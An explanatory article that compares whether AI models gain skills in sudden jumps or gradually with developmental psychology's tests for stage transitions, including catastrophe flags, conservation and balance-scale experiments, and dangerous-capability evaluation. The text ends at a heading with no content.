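# Do AI Models Acquire Skills in Jumps or Gradually? Stage Transitions, Measurement Artifacts and Early Warning of Dangerous Capabilities

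## What does it mean for a skill to arrive all at once?

AI models gain abilities as developers make them larger and train them for longer and on more data. Researchers disagree about whether an ability arrives in a jump or builds up gradually and only appears to jump because of how it is measured. Developmental psychologists had the same dispute about children decades earlier, and while trying to settle it they developed definitions and tests that also apply, with some adjustment, to neural networks.

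This question matters most to people who test AI models for hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Suppose a tester gives a model a hundred attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, and it fails every time. The developer will train a larger model next and wants to know what this result implies for that one. Zero successes in n independent attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, here 3 percent, but this bound applies only to the present model. Predicting how the larger model will do requires knowing how abilities grow. If they grow gradually, the tester can watch for a small rise before a large one, but if they jump, the last test before the jump may look just like one taken long before it. The test may also have failed to bring out an ability the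 present model already has.

### Training, loss and capability tests

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. During training, a program repeatedly compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. This reduces the network's average error, called the loss. The error for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1.

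Loss falls with size in a regular way. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve such as

L(N) = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is a floor below which the loss does not fall, and A and α are constants that they estimate from the data. With α = 0.3, a tenfold larger model halves the distance between its loss and the floor. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. Similar ones exist for the amount of data and of computing power, and developers use them to forecast a model's loss before they pay for its training. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and no term in the formula stands for arithmetic or for hacking.

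Measuring a particular ability therefore requires a capability test. The tester picks a set of tasks, decides what counts as success, gives the model instructions and perhaps tools such as a command line, and records the share of tasks it solves. A network that has only learned to continue text can take such a test because almost any task can be written as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation, where the tester writes an unfinished sentence that should end with the Swahili for "artificial intelligence".

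### Three time axes

Someone who reports a jump may have any of three sequences in mind, and only the first follows a single learner through time.

During one training run, developers save copies of the network at intervals and can test the copies in order. This is the closest equivalent to following one child from month to month.

On a curve that plots skill against model size, each point is a different network, which its developer trained from scratch and tested when it was finished. The curve compares different learners, as a psychologist does by testing five-year-olds and eight-year-olds on the same afternoon rather than following one child for three years. Most of the early reports of emergent abilities (abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones) make this kind of comparison. Stanford HAI, for example, plotted accuracy against the computing power used in training.

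From one public release to the next, almost everything changes at once, including the model's size, its training data and methods, the tools around it, and often the tests. The developer also chooses when to release. Governments and the public encounter new abilities through these releases.

Evidence that a skill arrives suddenly or gradually along one axis does not settle how it arrives along another. If a success rate climbs smoothly from 2 to 50 percent as training compute grows tenfold, and each release uses ten times the compute of the last, the public sees a nearly useless model and then a capable one, even though there was no jump along the size axis. A network may also pick up a skill within a short stretch of its training run, but if every finished model has gone through that stretch, the curves across sizes and releases are flat.

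### Abrupt, predictable, discrete

A change in performance is abrupt if a small change in whatever drives it has a large effect. This is separate from whether the change is predictable, which depends on what the forecaster knows. Water freezes abruptly, for example, but at a temperature known in advance. Gradual changes can also go unforeseen, such as a harbour silting up over thirty years. Stanford HAI wrote of model behaviour that can "unpredictably surge" at a certain scale, but evidence that a change is abrupt doesn't show that it was unpredictable.

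Discreteness is harder to define. In *Detection of developmental transitions*, the psychologists Hartelman and Molenaar complain that their colleagues often describe a transition as a "large and rapid change", from which it is hard to derive an empirical criterion. They define a transition in terms of stability. The learner's level of performance, x, is like the position of a ball on a landscape V. The ball rolls downhill according to dx/dt = −dV/dx and can rest only where the ground is level. Its resting state is stable in a valley, where it returns after a small push, and unstable on a hilltop, where a small push sends it away. The shape of the landscape depends on a control variable c, such as practice, data or model size, which changes smoothly and drives the change in performance.

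The landscape V = (x − c)² has a single valley, with its bottom at x = c. As c grows, the ball moves with it, and if c stops halfway, the ball stays halfway. Other landscapes have two valleys with a ridge between them. As c grows, the valley that holds the ball becomes shallower and finally disappears, and the ball rolls into the other one. Wherever c stops, the ball settles in one of the valleys, never on the ridge.

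The first case is a continuous change, called an acceleration when it is fast, in which every intermediate level could persist. The second is a stage transition, a change between two stable ways of performing in which the states between them are unstable. Hartelman and Molenaar's example of an acceleration is the S-shaped logistic growth curve. Even where the curve is steep, each value of c has one value of x, and a learner held at that c would stay there. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, extend the point to regression models in general. A smooth formula that gives one score for each setting of its inputs can speed up but cannot jump. An analyst can add a threshold by hand, but the formula then describes the jump without explaining it. A third possibility is a measurement artifact, a feature of the curve that comes from scoring, averaging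 or the timing of tests and not from the learner.

If an ability improves faster and faster as models get larger, models at more closely spaced sizes will show intermediate scores, so testing more of them gives testers more warning. If the ability goes through a stage transition, no model will have a stable, partial form of it, however closely the sizes are spaced.

### Piaget's stages and Brainerd's objection

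The psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking passes through stages in a fixed order. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists four: sensorimotor until 18 to 24 months, preoperational from two to seven years, concrete operational from seven to eleven, and formal operational from about eleven. The best-known test of whether a child has moved from the second stage to the third is the conservation task, which the psychologist Han van der Maas describes in *Transitions in complex systems*. An adult shows a child two equal balls of clay, and the child agrees that they weigh the same. The adult then rolls one into a sausage and asks whether they still weigh the same. Younger children tend to answer that the longer piece weighs more.

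Any researcher can cut a continuous process into segments and call them stages, but Piaget believed his stages were natural divisions. He compared them to the classifications of zoology and botany, as *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* (Winstanley, 2022) recounts.

Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, doubted that developmental stages explain anything. A mother who asks why her son sucks his thumb, and is told that he is in the oral stage, has learned only that he sucks his thumb. Brainerd argued that to avoid this circularity, a stage theory must name causes that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour, and that Piaget's theory did not. This is easier with neural networks, since researchers can count parameters and training steps without testing the model. But it is still circular to say that a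 model can multiply because it has passed a critical scale, if the only evidence of that scale is that the model can multiply.

Later writers attribute a narrower objection to Brainerd. *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004) summarizes it as the claim that a discontinuity is not a testable prediction, because nobody can distinguish it from a continuous acceleration. The difficulty is real, since a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of test scores if it is steep enough. In replying to commentators, Brainerd raised the related problem that there is no rule for how big a change must be before it becomes a change in kind.

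In the same reply, Brainerd was more hopeful than the summary suggests. He thought abruptness could be tested, and proposed a model in which a child answers correctly with probability zero, then with a constant probability between zero and one, then with probability one, and moves between these states all at once. Researchers could fit the model to records of children learning a concept and check whether it predicted, for instance, the total number of errors. His preliminary results favoured three discrete states for a conservation concept. He also warned that development that looks smooth over several years may consist of many sudden acquisitions, one concept at a time, and that warning applies to AI too.

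Van der Maas and Molenaar deny that models of this type test for discontinuity. Their own answer to the objection is that if the middle states are unstable, a learner should show other signs besides a steep curve. *Stagewise cognitive development*, their 1992 paper, lists these signs, called catastrophe flags, which they derived from the mathematics of such landscapes. The flags can distinguish a stage transition from an acceleration even when the two curves are equally steep.

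None of this showed that Piaget's theory as a whole was right. Children grasp the conservation of matter before that of weight, and of weight before volume, although Piaget held that all three need the same mental structure. Winstanley also reports large differences between cultures in when children master such tasks. Looking back in *Transitions in complex systems*, van der Maas is fairly confident of having clarified what a transition is, but calls the proof of the stage theory "debatable".

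### Competence, performance and elicitation

A child may fail the conservation task because they misunderstood the question. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, psychologists distinguish competence, what the learner could do, from performance, what a particular test brings out. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with a student who lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating, and another who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety.

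In 1969 the psychologists John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill put the distinction into a formula, which van der Maas and Molenaar reproduce:

P(+) = Pa × Pb^(1−k)

P(+) is the probability that a child succeeds on a task. Pa is the probability that the relevant mental operation is working in that child, and Pb is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for harder tasks. k ranges from 0, where the task's difficulty has its full effect, to 1, where it has none. On a hard task with Pb = 0.1, a child with complete competence (Pa = 1) succeeds 10 percent of the time when k = 0, about 32 percent when k = 0.5, and always when k = 1. The score rises tenfold with no change in competence. The formula is weak, as van der Maas and Molenaar point out, because nobody can measure Pa directly and k has no clear psychological meaning.

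Researchers can examine language models more closely because they can read the probabilities a model assigns to text. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same knowledge with a less demanding and a more demanding method. For grammar, the less demanding method checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to the same sentence ending in "chairs". The more demanding one shows the model both sentences and asks which is more grammatical. For reasoning problems, they compared choosing among given answers with producing one. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was widest in models with fewer parameters and less training.

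That pattern can make scores rise more steeply than the knowledge behind them. In a made-up example, a small model has learned 60 percent of the answers but gives only 20 percent on the test, while a large model has learned 80 percent and gives 75 percent. The score rises by 55 points, though knowledge rises by only 20. Hu and Frank varied model size and training time separately and found that the gap between knowledge and score shrank as either increased, though they explicitly do not treat a small model as a model of a young child.

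The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes this view and suggests instead that, if the distinction applies at all, a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words and its performance in what it does when prompted. This works for grammar but is much less useful for a skill like breaking into a network, where success takes a long series of actions and no single probability represents the skill.

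Testers use prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and computing time to bring out such abilities, a process called elicitation. Weak elicitation produces a low score even when the model is capable, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the things that can lower the score. The methods that work can also change with scale. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that, on grade-school mathematics problems, prompting a model to write out intermediate steps gave worse results than asking for the answer directly until training compute reached about 10²² operations, and much better results above that. A tester who dropped the method after it failed on small models would have underestimated models above that threshold.

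## How do developmental scientists test for a real stage transition?

Better elicitation brings a score closer to what a learner can do, but even a perfect record of scores would not answer Brainerd's objection, because, as *Transitions in complex systems* acknowledges, an acceleration and a stage transition can produce exactly the same series of scores. Speed does not settle the question, since a stage transition can be slow. A ball whose valley has disappeared still needs time to roll into the next one, and the climate can take hundreds of years to pass into an ice age.

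Van der Maas and Molenaar's approach starts from an experiment that is often impossible to carry out. Partway through the change, the experimenter holds the control variable constant and keeps watching the learner. The change is a stage transition if the learner still moves on to a stable state, and an acceleration if the learner stays at the intermediate level.

If you push the middle of an upright business card sideways, it bends as far as you push, stays there while you hold it, and springs back when you let go. If you also squeeze the card between top and bottom, it bows to the left or right and stays bowed after the sideways push ends, and you can't keep it flat in between. Psychologists can't stop a child's maturation halfway to run the same kind of test, so they rely on the catastrophe flags, which follow from a mathematical model of the squeezed card.

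### The cusp model

Catastrophe theory is the branch of mathematics that describes how a smooth change in a landscape can create or remove valleys. Its founder, René Thom, proved that there are only seven basic ways for this to happen when there are at most four control variables. The simplest one that produces jumps between two stable states is the cusp:

V(X) = −aX − ½bX² + ¼X⁴

X is again the learner's level of performance, and a and b are control variables. The normal variable, a, tilts the landscape to one side. The splitting variable, b, determines whether the landscape can have two valleys. In the card example, a is the sideways push and b is the squeeze.

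The ball's speed and direction, −dV/dX, are now given by a + bX − X³, so it can rest only where

X³ − bX − a = 0

This equation has either one solution or three, apart from borderline cases. A resting point is a valley if the second derivative of V, 3X² − b, is positive there. When there are three solutions, the outer two are valleys and the middle one is the top of the ridge between them.

A valley disappears at the moment it merges with the ridge. There the second derivative is zero as well, which means X² = b/3. Putting this into the equation for the resting points gives a = −(2b/3)X, and squaring both sides gives

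27a² = 4b³

These are the jump lines. With b = 2, a² is 32/27, so the jumps fall at a = +1.09 and a = −1.09. (The prose of the textbook chapter gives about 1.5 for this case, which does not fit its own formula.)

Suppose that b stays at 2 while a rises slowly from −2. At first there is only one valley, at X = −1.77. By a = 0 there are two, at −1.41 and +1.41, but the ball is still in the left one because nothing has pushed it over the ridge. At a = 1.09 the left valley, now at −0.82, merges with the ridge and vanishes, and the ball rolls to +1.63. If a then falls, the ball stays in the right valley until that valley vanishes at a = −1.09, and then it rolls left. Between the two jump lines, the same control variables can therefore go with either of two levels of performance, depending on the learner's history, which is called hysteresis. Random disturbances reduce hysteresis, because a strong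 enough knock carries the ball over a low ridge before the valley vanishes. With a lot of noise, the two jumps can happen at the same value of a.

When b is negative, there is a single valley for every value of a, so the ball never jumps, though it can still move very fast as a changes. The slope of X against a is 1/(3X² − b), which at X = 0 is 10 for b = −0.1 and 100 for b = −0.01. The same formula can therefore produce arbitrarily steep accelerations without a stage transition, which requires a positive b.

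Van der Maas and Molenaar chose two opposing control variables for conservation. The first, perceptual misleadingness, is how strongly the look of the glasses or the clay suggests the wrong answer. The second is the child's cognitive capacity. Roughly, their difference acts as a and their sum as b. When both are low, children guess. When only misleadingness is high, they score below chance because they consistently pick the taller glass. When both are high, there are two valleys, and a child may be in either. Very young children reportedly score at chance, four- to six-year-olds below it and older children above it. The model matches this order only with an added assumption about how the two variables change with age. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the model preliminary and had no evidence for their choice of cognitive capacity.

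### The eight catastrophe flags

The physicist Robert Gilmore listed eight signs that a system is near or between the jump lines. Developmental researchers had already looked for some of them separately. In a 1992 paper, van der Maas and Molenaar showed that spurts, two-peaked score distributions and unsteady answers should all appear together if a stage transition is real.

A *sudden jump* is a large change in performance when the control variable moves only a little. *Bimodality* means that scores cluster around two values, one for each valley. *Inaccessibility* means that the level in between is unstable, so a learner cannot stay there even when someone tries to keep them there. *A phase transition model for the speed-accuracy trade-off in response time experiments* (Dutilh et al., 2011) proposes that people who must decide quickly either guess or respond to what they see, with nothing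 in between. Dutilh and colleagues tested this with a game, described in van der Maas's textbook chapter, in which players decided whether strings of letters were words and earned most when they got close to 75 percent right. Players could have earned the reward by answering with the same moderate care throughout, but they reached the target by switching between fast guessing and slower, accurate answering. The game comes close to a direct test of inaccessibility because it rewarded players for staying at the level in between.

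*Hysteresis* is the delay between the upward and the downward jump. *Divergence* occurs when the splitting variable, *b*, rises from below zero while *a* stays near zero. One valley splits into two, and learners who started almost alike end up far apart. Van der Maas's example is a 1949 survey about demobilization, in which the opinions of people with weak feelings formed one cluster and those of people with strong feelings formed two. This is weaker evidence of divergence than it seems, since people with strong feelings may simply choose the ends of the scale.

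The remaining three flags appear because a valley flattens before it vanishes. *Anomalous variance* means that performance fluctuates more. *Divergence of linear response* means that a small push has an unusually large effect. *Critical slowing down* means that the learner takes longer to return to their usual level after a push. In the cusp, a small displacement shrinks to about 37 percent of its size in a time of 1/(3X² − b). For b = 2 and a ball in the left valley, this time is 0.25 at a = 0, 1 at a = 1 and about 3.4 at a = 1.08, just short of the jump. The same expression governs the size of the fluctuations and the effect of a push, so the three flags are not independent evidence. Because they appear before the jump, other researchers have tried to use them to forecast one.

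| Flag | Data it requires | How well it separates a stage transition from an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Many closely spaced tests of the same learner | Poorly: a steep smooth curve looks the same |
| Bimodality | A single test of many learners | Poorly: a fast change leaves most learners either before it or after it |
| Inaccessibility | Attempts to hold learners at a middle level | Well, but poorly if the only evidence is a gap in the scores |
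| Hysteresis | A control variable that the experimenter can move slowly up and down | Well, once the experimenter has ruled out late responses |
| Divergence | Control over the splitting variable | Well in theory, though experimenters can seldom arrange it |
| Anomalous variance | Repeated tests of the same learner around the change | Moderately: some smooth changes also raise variance |
| Divergence of linear response | Small disturbances of known size | Moderately, for the same reason |
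| Critical slowing down | Disturbances, with closely timed measurements of the recovery | Moderately, for the same reason |

Van der Maas and Molenaar treat the sudden jump and bimodality as necessary but not sufficient. They rate the other six flags as both necessary and sufficient, but warn that any such rating depends on the rival models. Their rating is too generous for the flags in the last three rows. In a cusp with b = −0.1, which has no jump, the recovery time at a = 0 is 10, longer than in the example above just before its jump. Scores on yes-or-no questions also have a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so the variance peaks at p = 0.5 for any learner who passes through that level, however gradually. The strongest evidence for a stage transition is therefore hysteresis and inaccessibility, along with the agreement of several flags. Even that agreement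 is open to dispute, since Schapiro and McClelland reported the flags in a neural network in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*.

Bimodality also depends on the scale of measurement. Hartelman and Molenaar simulated a system with two stable states and recorded its position both as x and as x + x³. The second scale preserves the order of the observations and stretches the distances between them, yet the two histograms had different numbers of peaks. They proposed counting how often a series of measurements crosses each level. The number of peaks in these counts stays the same when the scale changes, but the method requires many observations at short intervals. They also showed that if an analyst can stretch the scale freely at each value of the control variable, a cusp can be fitted perfectly to any finite set of data, even points on a straight line. The cusp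 model is therefore testable only if the analyst limits such adjustments in advance.

### The conservation experiments

In 1978, Brainerd accepted that spurts in development would be some reason to believe in stages, but he argued that the data showed gradual change. Van der Maas and Molenaar knew of no study that had followed individual children closely enough to show a sudden jump in conservation. The usual interview requires an adult for every child at every session, so they wrote a computer version that children could take alone.

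The program shows two identical glasses and pours the contents of one into a glass of a different width. The child then chooses which glass holds more or answers that they hold the same amount. Some items have equal amounts at different heights, and others have unequal amounts at the same height. A child who judges by height consistently gets both kinds wrong, so researchers can tell a wrong rule from guessing. Easy items, where height gives the right answer, help identify children who guess. The program and the standard interview agreed on whether the child understood conservation for 79 of 94 children aged 6 to 11.

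In the main study, 101 children from four classes at one school took the test in 11 sessions over seven months. They were 6.2 to 10.6 years old at the start. Forty-two used the height rule but never the correct rule, 20 used the correct rule but never the height rule, and 8 mostly guessed or fitted no group. The other 31 used both rules at some point, which made them potentially transitional. Of these, 24 had a sharp rise in score between two adjacent sessions, within about three weeks. The average score of the 70 children outside the transitional group did not change noticeably over the seven months.

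To judge how sharp the rise was, van der Maas and Molenaar shifted the 24 records in time so that the jumps lined up. They then used a regression to estimate how much two variables contributed to the scores. One rose steadily with the session number, and the other was 0 before the jump and 1 after it. Together they accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores, nearly all of it from the jump variable (t = 20.25, against 1.57 for the steady trend, which was not statistically significant). The jump variable alone fit the scores better than a sixth-degree polynomial in the session number.

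The regression is weaker evidence of a jump than these figures suggest. The researchers had selected the children who rose sharply and lined up their records at the rise, so a step was almost bound to fit better than a line. Hartelman and Molenaar also point out, about statistical tests for cusps in general, that the serious alternative to a jump is a steep S-shaped curve, which a line represents very badly. Such a curve can look as abrupt as the 24 children's records if no test falls during the climb. Data from 265 of the 1,111 scheduled tests were missing, which widened some of the gaps between tests.

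Van der Maas and Molenaar write that their result "does not prove that this sharp increase is catastrophic" and that a continuous acceleration could explain it, because the sessions may have been too far apart. One child did change from consistently wrong to consistently right answers within a single session, during a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of the test. A smooth change in this child would have had to happen within that pause, but a fast change is not evidence that the middle level was unstable.

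Their search for anomalous variance gave mixed results. When the program repeated four items at the end of the test, transitional children contradicted themselves less often than children who guessed. Switching back and forth between rules did not distinguish the transitional group either, but one unusual rule did, which was to answer "equal" to every item, even when the amounts differed. Transitional children produced 15 of the 27 cases, and seven of them used this rule just before they began to answer correctly. They may have discovered that pouring doesn't change the amount and applied the idea too widely. Even so, the rule made up only 6 percent of the transitional group's answer patterns, against 5 percent in the small group of guessers.

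The search for hysteresis was less successful. An adult rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimetres long, then shortened it through the same lengths. At each length, 65 children compared its weight with that of an untouched ball. If the misleading appearance is a control variable, a transitional child should start to give a wrong answer at one length on the way up and return to the earlier answer at a shorter length on the way down. Forty-three children were right throughout. Eleven sequences of answers contained an interpretable switch, but only two followed the predicted order. In five, the child switched back at a longer length than the one where they first switched, the opposite of hysteresis. One sequence had both switches at the same length, and three had only one switch. Eighty children took a computer version with liquid, which produced four hysteresis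 patterns. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the weight results inconclusive and suggested that the steps between lengths may have been poorly chosen.

Better evidence comes from another part of the same study, in which children indicated how high the water would stand in the second glass. They could give any level, so the answer format did not force a gap. Hartelman and Molenaar analysed 721 of these responses and found two clusters, one at the correct level and one at the water level in the first glass. The second stable state appeared at about age seven. They measured how much they had to blur the data before the split disappeared, and compared this amount with simulated data from a borderline case. The real data needed more blurring than 87 percent of the simulated sets. Hartelman and Molenaar treat 0.87 as the probability that a transition is present, but in an ordinary significance test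 it corresponds to p = 0.13, which does not meet the usual standard of 0.05. They used age as the control variable only for illustration, because the study had not measured misleadingness or capacity.

The conservation experiments thus support the flags that discriminate least, and leave the more demanding ones open.

### Mixture models and hidden Markov models

Judging by eye whether a histogram has two peaks is unreliable, so researchers compare statistical models. A mixture model treats the scores as coming from two or more groups, each with its own distribution. For two groups with normal distributions,

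f(X) = p N(μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − p) N(μ₂, σ₂)

where p is the share of learners in the first group and μ and σ are the mean and spread of each group. The researcher fits this formula and a rival with a single group to the same scores, and compares them with a measure such as the BIC, which penalizes a model for extra adjustable numbers. The model with the lower BIC is the better one.

*It's a Catastrophe!* (Visser and Speekenbrink, 2014) applied the method to 779 people who had answered four questions about a balance beam. Of these, 202 got every answer wrong, 449 got every answer right, and 128 fell in between. A model with two groups, one with a 5 percent chance of getting each item right and the other with a 95 percent chance, had a BIC of 1,822 (lower is better). A model in which the chance of success rose smoothly with age had a BIC of 2,647. This is strong evidence against that smooth model,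 which gives everyone of the same age the same chance of success. It is weaker evidence against gradual learning, because people of the same age may be at different points on a steep curve. In a second example, on political attitudes, the two-group model had only a slightly lower BIC than the one-group model (4,162 versus 4,165).

A mixture model cannot show how anyone got from one group to the other. A hidden Markov model can, because it follows the same learner over time. At each trial the learner is in one of several states that the researcher cannot observe directly. Each state has its own typical responses, and the chance of changing state before the next trial depends on the present state and on the control variable z:

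P(state 2 next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η₀ + η₁z)))

The constants η₀ and η₁ depend on the learner's current state. The probability is one half at z = −η₀/η₁. If this point is higher for learners in state 1 than for learners in state 2, learners tend to stay in their current state, as hysteresis requires.

Visser and Speekenbrink tested whether people switch strategies at different points depending on the direction of change, using data from one participant in the experiments by Dutilh and colleagues. In these experiments, the reward shifted gradually from speed to accuracy and back over three series of trials. The fitted model had a fast state, with 53 percent of answers correct, and a slow state, with 90 percent correct. On a scale where 0 rewards only speed and 1 only accuracy, the participant had an even chance of switching from guessing to careful answering at 0.46, and of switching back at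 0.21. A version of the model that forced the two points to be equal fitted much worse (χ² = 52.4 with one degree of freedom, p < 0.001).

Someone who is slow to notice a change in the rewards would also switch late in both directions. Such a delay and two stable states look the same in the model, so the experiment has to distinguish them. In a study of how people see moving dots, van der Maas and two colleagues allowed participants to respond only after a trial had ended and varied how far each trial went. They could then work out where the perception had changed, regardless of any delay in reporting it, and they still found hysteresis.

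Van der Maas recommends looking first for bimodality, meaning two separate clusters of scores, because this takes only one round of testing and a clear failure to find two clusters counts against a stage transition. He often looked for such clusters in arithmetic scores but "never found anything convincing", which led him to rethink his hypothesis. A child may therefore come to understand conservation through a stage transition but learn arithmetic gradually, so researchers have to test each skill separately.

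## Can a gradual learner show the same signs?

The fiercest argument over the catastrophe flags is about a task in which children predict how a balance scale will tip. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, call it the "primary battlefield" between two views of development. On one view, children follow distinct rules and replace one rule with the next. On the other, they combine several features of a problem at once and gradually change how much importance they give each one. Psychologists looked for the flags in the answers of both children and small neural networks. The networks allow a sharper test because the researchers know how they learn.

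### The task and Siegler's rules

An adult shows a child a beam with equally spaced pegs on both sides of its pivot, puts identical weights on some of the pegs and holds the beam still with a pin. The child predicts whether the beam would tip left, tip right or stay level without the pin. To be right every time, the child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the two products, called torques.

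In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. With Rule I, they look only at the number of weights. With Rule II, they also consider distance, but only when the two sides have equal numbers of weights. With Rule III, they always consider both, and they guess or improvise when weight and distance point to different sides. With Rule IV, which many adults never reach, they compare the torques on the two sides.

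The dispute is about the step from Rule I to Rule II. One kind of problem, the distance item, distinguishes the two rules. It has the same number of weights on each side of the beam, but at different distances from the fulcrum. A child using Rule I says the beam will stay level, while a child using Rule II says the side with the weights farther out will go down.

### Four flags in children

Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, looked for five flags in this step. They tested 314 children aged 6 to 10 in a first experiment and 302 in a second. They reported bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and the sudden jump, but did not find divergence.

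The first experiment included two short tests, each scored from 0 to 5. Children should score 1 if they use Rule I and 4 if they use Rule II. On the first test, 52 percent of the children scored 1 and 24 percent scored 4, while only 13 percent scored 2 or 3.

To look for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas used nine distance items in a row. Two weights stayed on the first peg on the left. Two weights on the right moved outwards from the second peg to the sixth, one peg per item, and then back again, so the difference in distance was 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A large difference is hard to overlook, and it might prompt a child on the verge of Rule II to take distance into account. With 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, three patterns are of interest:

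- 000111100 is hysteresis. The child starts to answer correctly at a difference of 4 and goes on doing so at 3 on the way down.
- 000111111 is a sudden jump with no return.
- 000111000 is the Maxwell pattern, in which the child switches up and back at the same point.

The Maxwell pattern, which is not a catastrophe flag, would appear in a child who is partly sensitive to distance and so notices large differences but misses small ones. A very noisy stage transition could also produce it.

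Seven children showed hysteresis, 26 a sudden jump and 11 the Maxwell pattern. Most of the others were either wrong or right throughout, and about 50 children's answers fitted none of these patterns. In a control test, the weights changed from black to white and back while the difference in distance stayed at 3. No child showed hysteresis or the Maxwell pattern in this test, but nine showed a sudden jump.

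Jansen and van der Maas concluded that the four flags strongly support a discontinuous change. The control test makes it unlikely that children switched back and forth merely because the questions were repetitive. But it cannot rule out a child with partial and slightly erratic sensitivity to distance, because the difference in distance never varied in that test. The most important flag also rests on only seven of 314 children.

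### A network that learns gradually

Five years earlier, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had applied tests from catastrophe theory to a neural network that the psychologist James McClelland had built for this task. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that networks of this type cannot reproduce what such tests find in children. If they were right, the flags could distinguish stage transitions from gradual learning, since they appeared in children but not in a gradual learner.

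McClelland's network is small, with 20 input units that represent the numbers of weights on the two sides of the beam and their distances from the fulcrum. Two hidden units receive the weight information and two others receive the distance information. All four feed into two output units, one for each side. An answer counts as "left side down" if the left output is above 2/3, "right side down" if it is below 1/3, and "balance" if it is in between.

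The training set contained all 625 arrangements of one to five weights at one to five distances. It also had nine extra copies of every arrangement with equal distances, which made weight the more useful cue and led the network to learn it first. After each item, the program adjusted the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error.

In 2009, Schapiro and McClelland ran the children's experiment on this network. They trained ten copies, tested each one after every pass through the training set from the 5th to the 60th, and counted each of the 560 test sessions as one child. Scores clustered at 1 and 4, as the children's had. They found 91 Maxwell patterns but no hysteresis or sudden jumps.

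That absence is weak evidence about gradual learning. Schapiro and McClelland kept the connection strengths fixed during the test, as in earlier simulations, and the network had no memory of previous items, so it gave the same answer to an item whether the series was ascending or descending. Such a learner cannot show hysteresis within a series of questions, however it learned.

### Adding noise and attention

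Schapiro and McClelland then made two changes. They added small random disturbances to the units' inputs, and they let the network's attention to weight and to distance adapt during the test. They represented attention by a number g, called the gain, in the formula for a hidden unit's activation:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × net))

Here net is the unit's total input. A higher g makes the unit respond more strongly to the same input. The weight units share one gain and the distance units share another, and both gains start at 1 in every test session.

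After each item, the program treats the network's own answer as the correct one. For example, if the outputs are 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, the answer is "left side down". The program then adjusts both gains to bring the outputs closer to 1 and 0, the values for that answer. The network gets no feedback on whether it was right.

A simplified calculation shows how this can produce hysteresis. Suppose the output for the side with the more distant weights is 1/(1 + exp(−0.3gd)), where d is the difference in distance, and the answer is correct when this output exceeds 2/3. With g = 1, the outputs for d = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.57, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.77, so the network first answers correctly at d = 3. Correct answers then increase g. If g has reached 1.3 when d returns to 2, the output is 0.69, and the network correctly answers an item it got wrong shortly before. At d = 1 the output is 0.60,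 and the answer is wrong again.

Thirty copies of the extended network took 1,680 tests, with these results:

| Pattern | Children (314) | Original network (560 sessions) | Extended network (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 7 (2.2%) | 0 | 34 (2.0%) |
| Sudden jump | 26 (8.3%) | 0 | 87 (5.2%) |
| Maxwell pattern | 11 (3.5%) | 91 (16.3%) | 92 (5.5%) |

The extended network showed the same four flags as the children, at similar rates, and neither showed divergence. In the control test, the network produced far fewer of these patterns: one case of hysteresis, seven sudden jumps and eight Maxwell patterns.

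Most of the network's jumps were very small. In 82 of its 87 sudden jumps, it was wrong at a difference of 1, right at 2, and right from then on. Such a record has one wrong answer, to the first item, which is identical to the last. Thirteen of the children's 26 sudden jumps had this form too. Of the network's 34 hysteresis patterns, 27 were one step wide, as were three of the children's seven.

Schapiro and McClelland do not think their network goes through a true discontinuity. Thomas, McClelland and colleagues agree in *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development*, where they attribute the network's hysteresis to relatively small changes in the activations of its units. The connection strengths, which hold what the network has learned in training, have no discontinuity because they change only by small steps. It is less clear that attention has none during the test. If the program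 presented one item over and over, an output just above the threshold of 2/3 would tend to rise towards 1, and an output just below it would tend to sink towards 1/2.

The network's hysteresis may therefore come from a real instability that lasts only for a test session and has no counterpart in long-term learning. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell this from an instability in long-term learning, so flags in behaviour do not by themselves show that a learner has replaced one rule with another.

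Some neural networks do have lasting stage transitions. Raijmakers and Molenaar describe a simulation of growing nerve cells in which the cells' average activity jumps while their connections grow gradually. These cells excite and inhibit one another in loops, whereas signals in McClelland's network run in only one direction. So the open question is whether the children's answers require a stage transition.

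### How far did the children jump?

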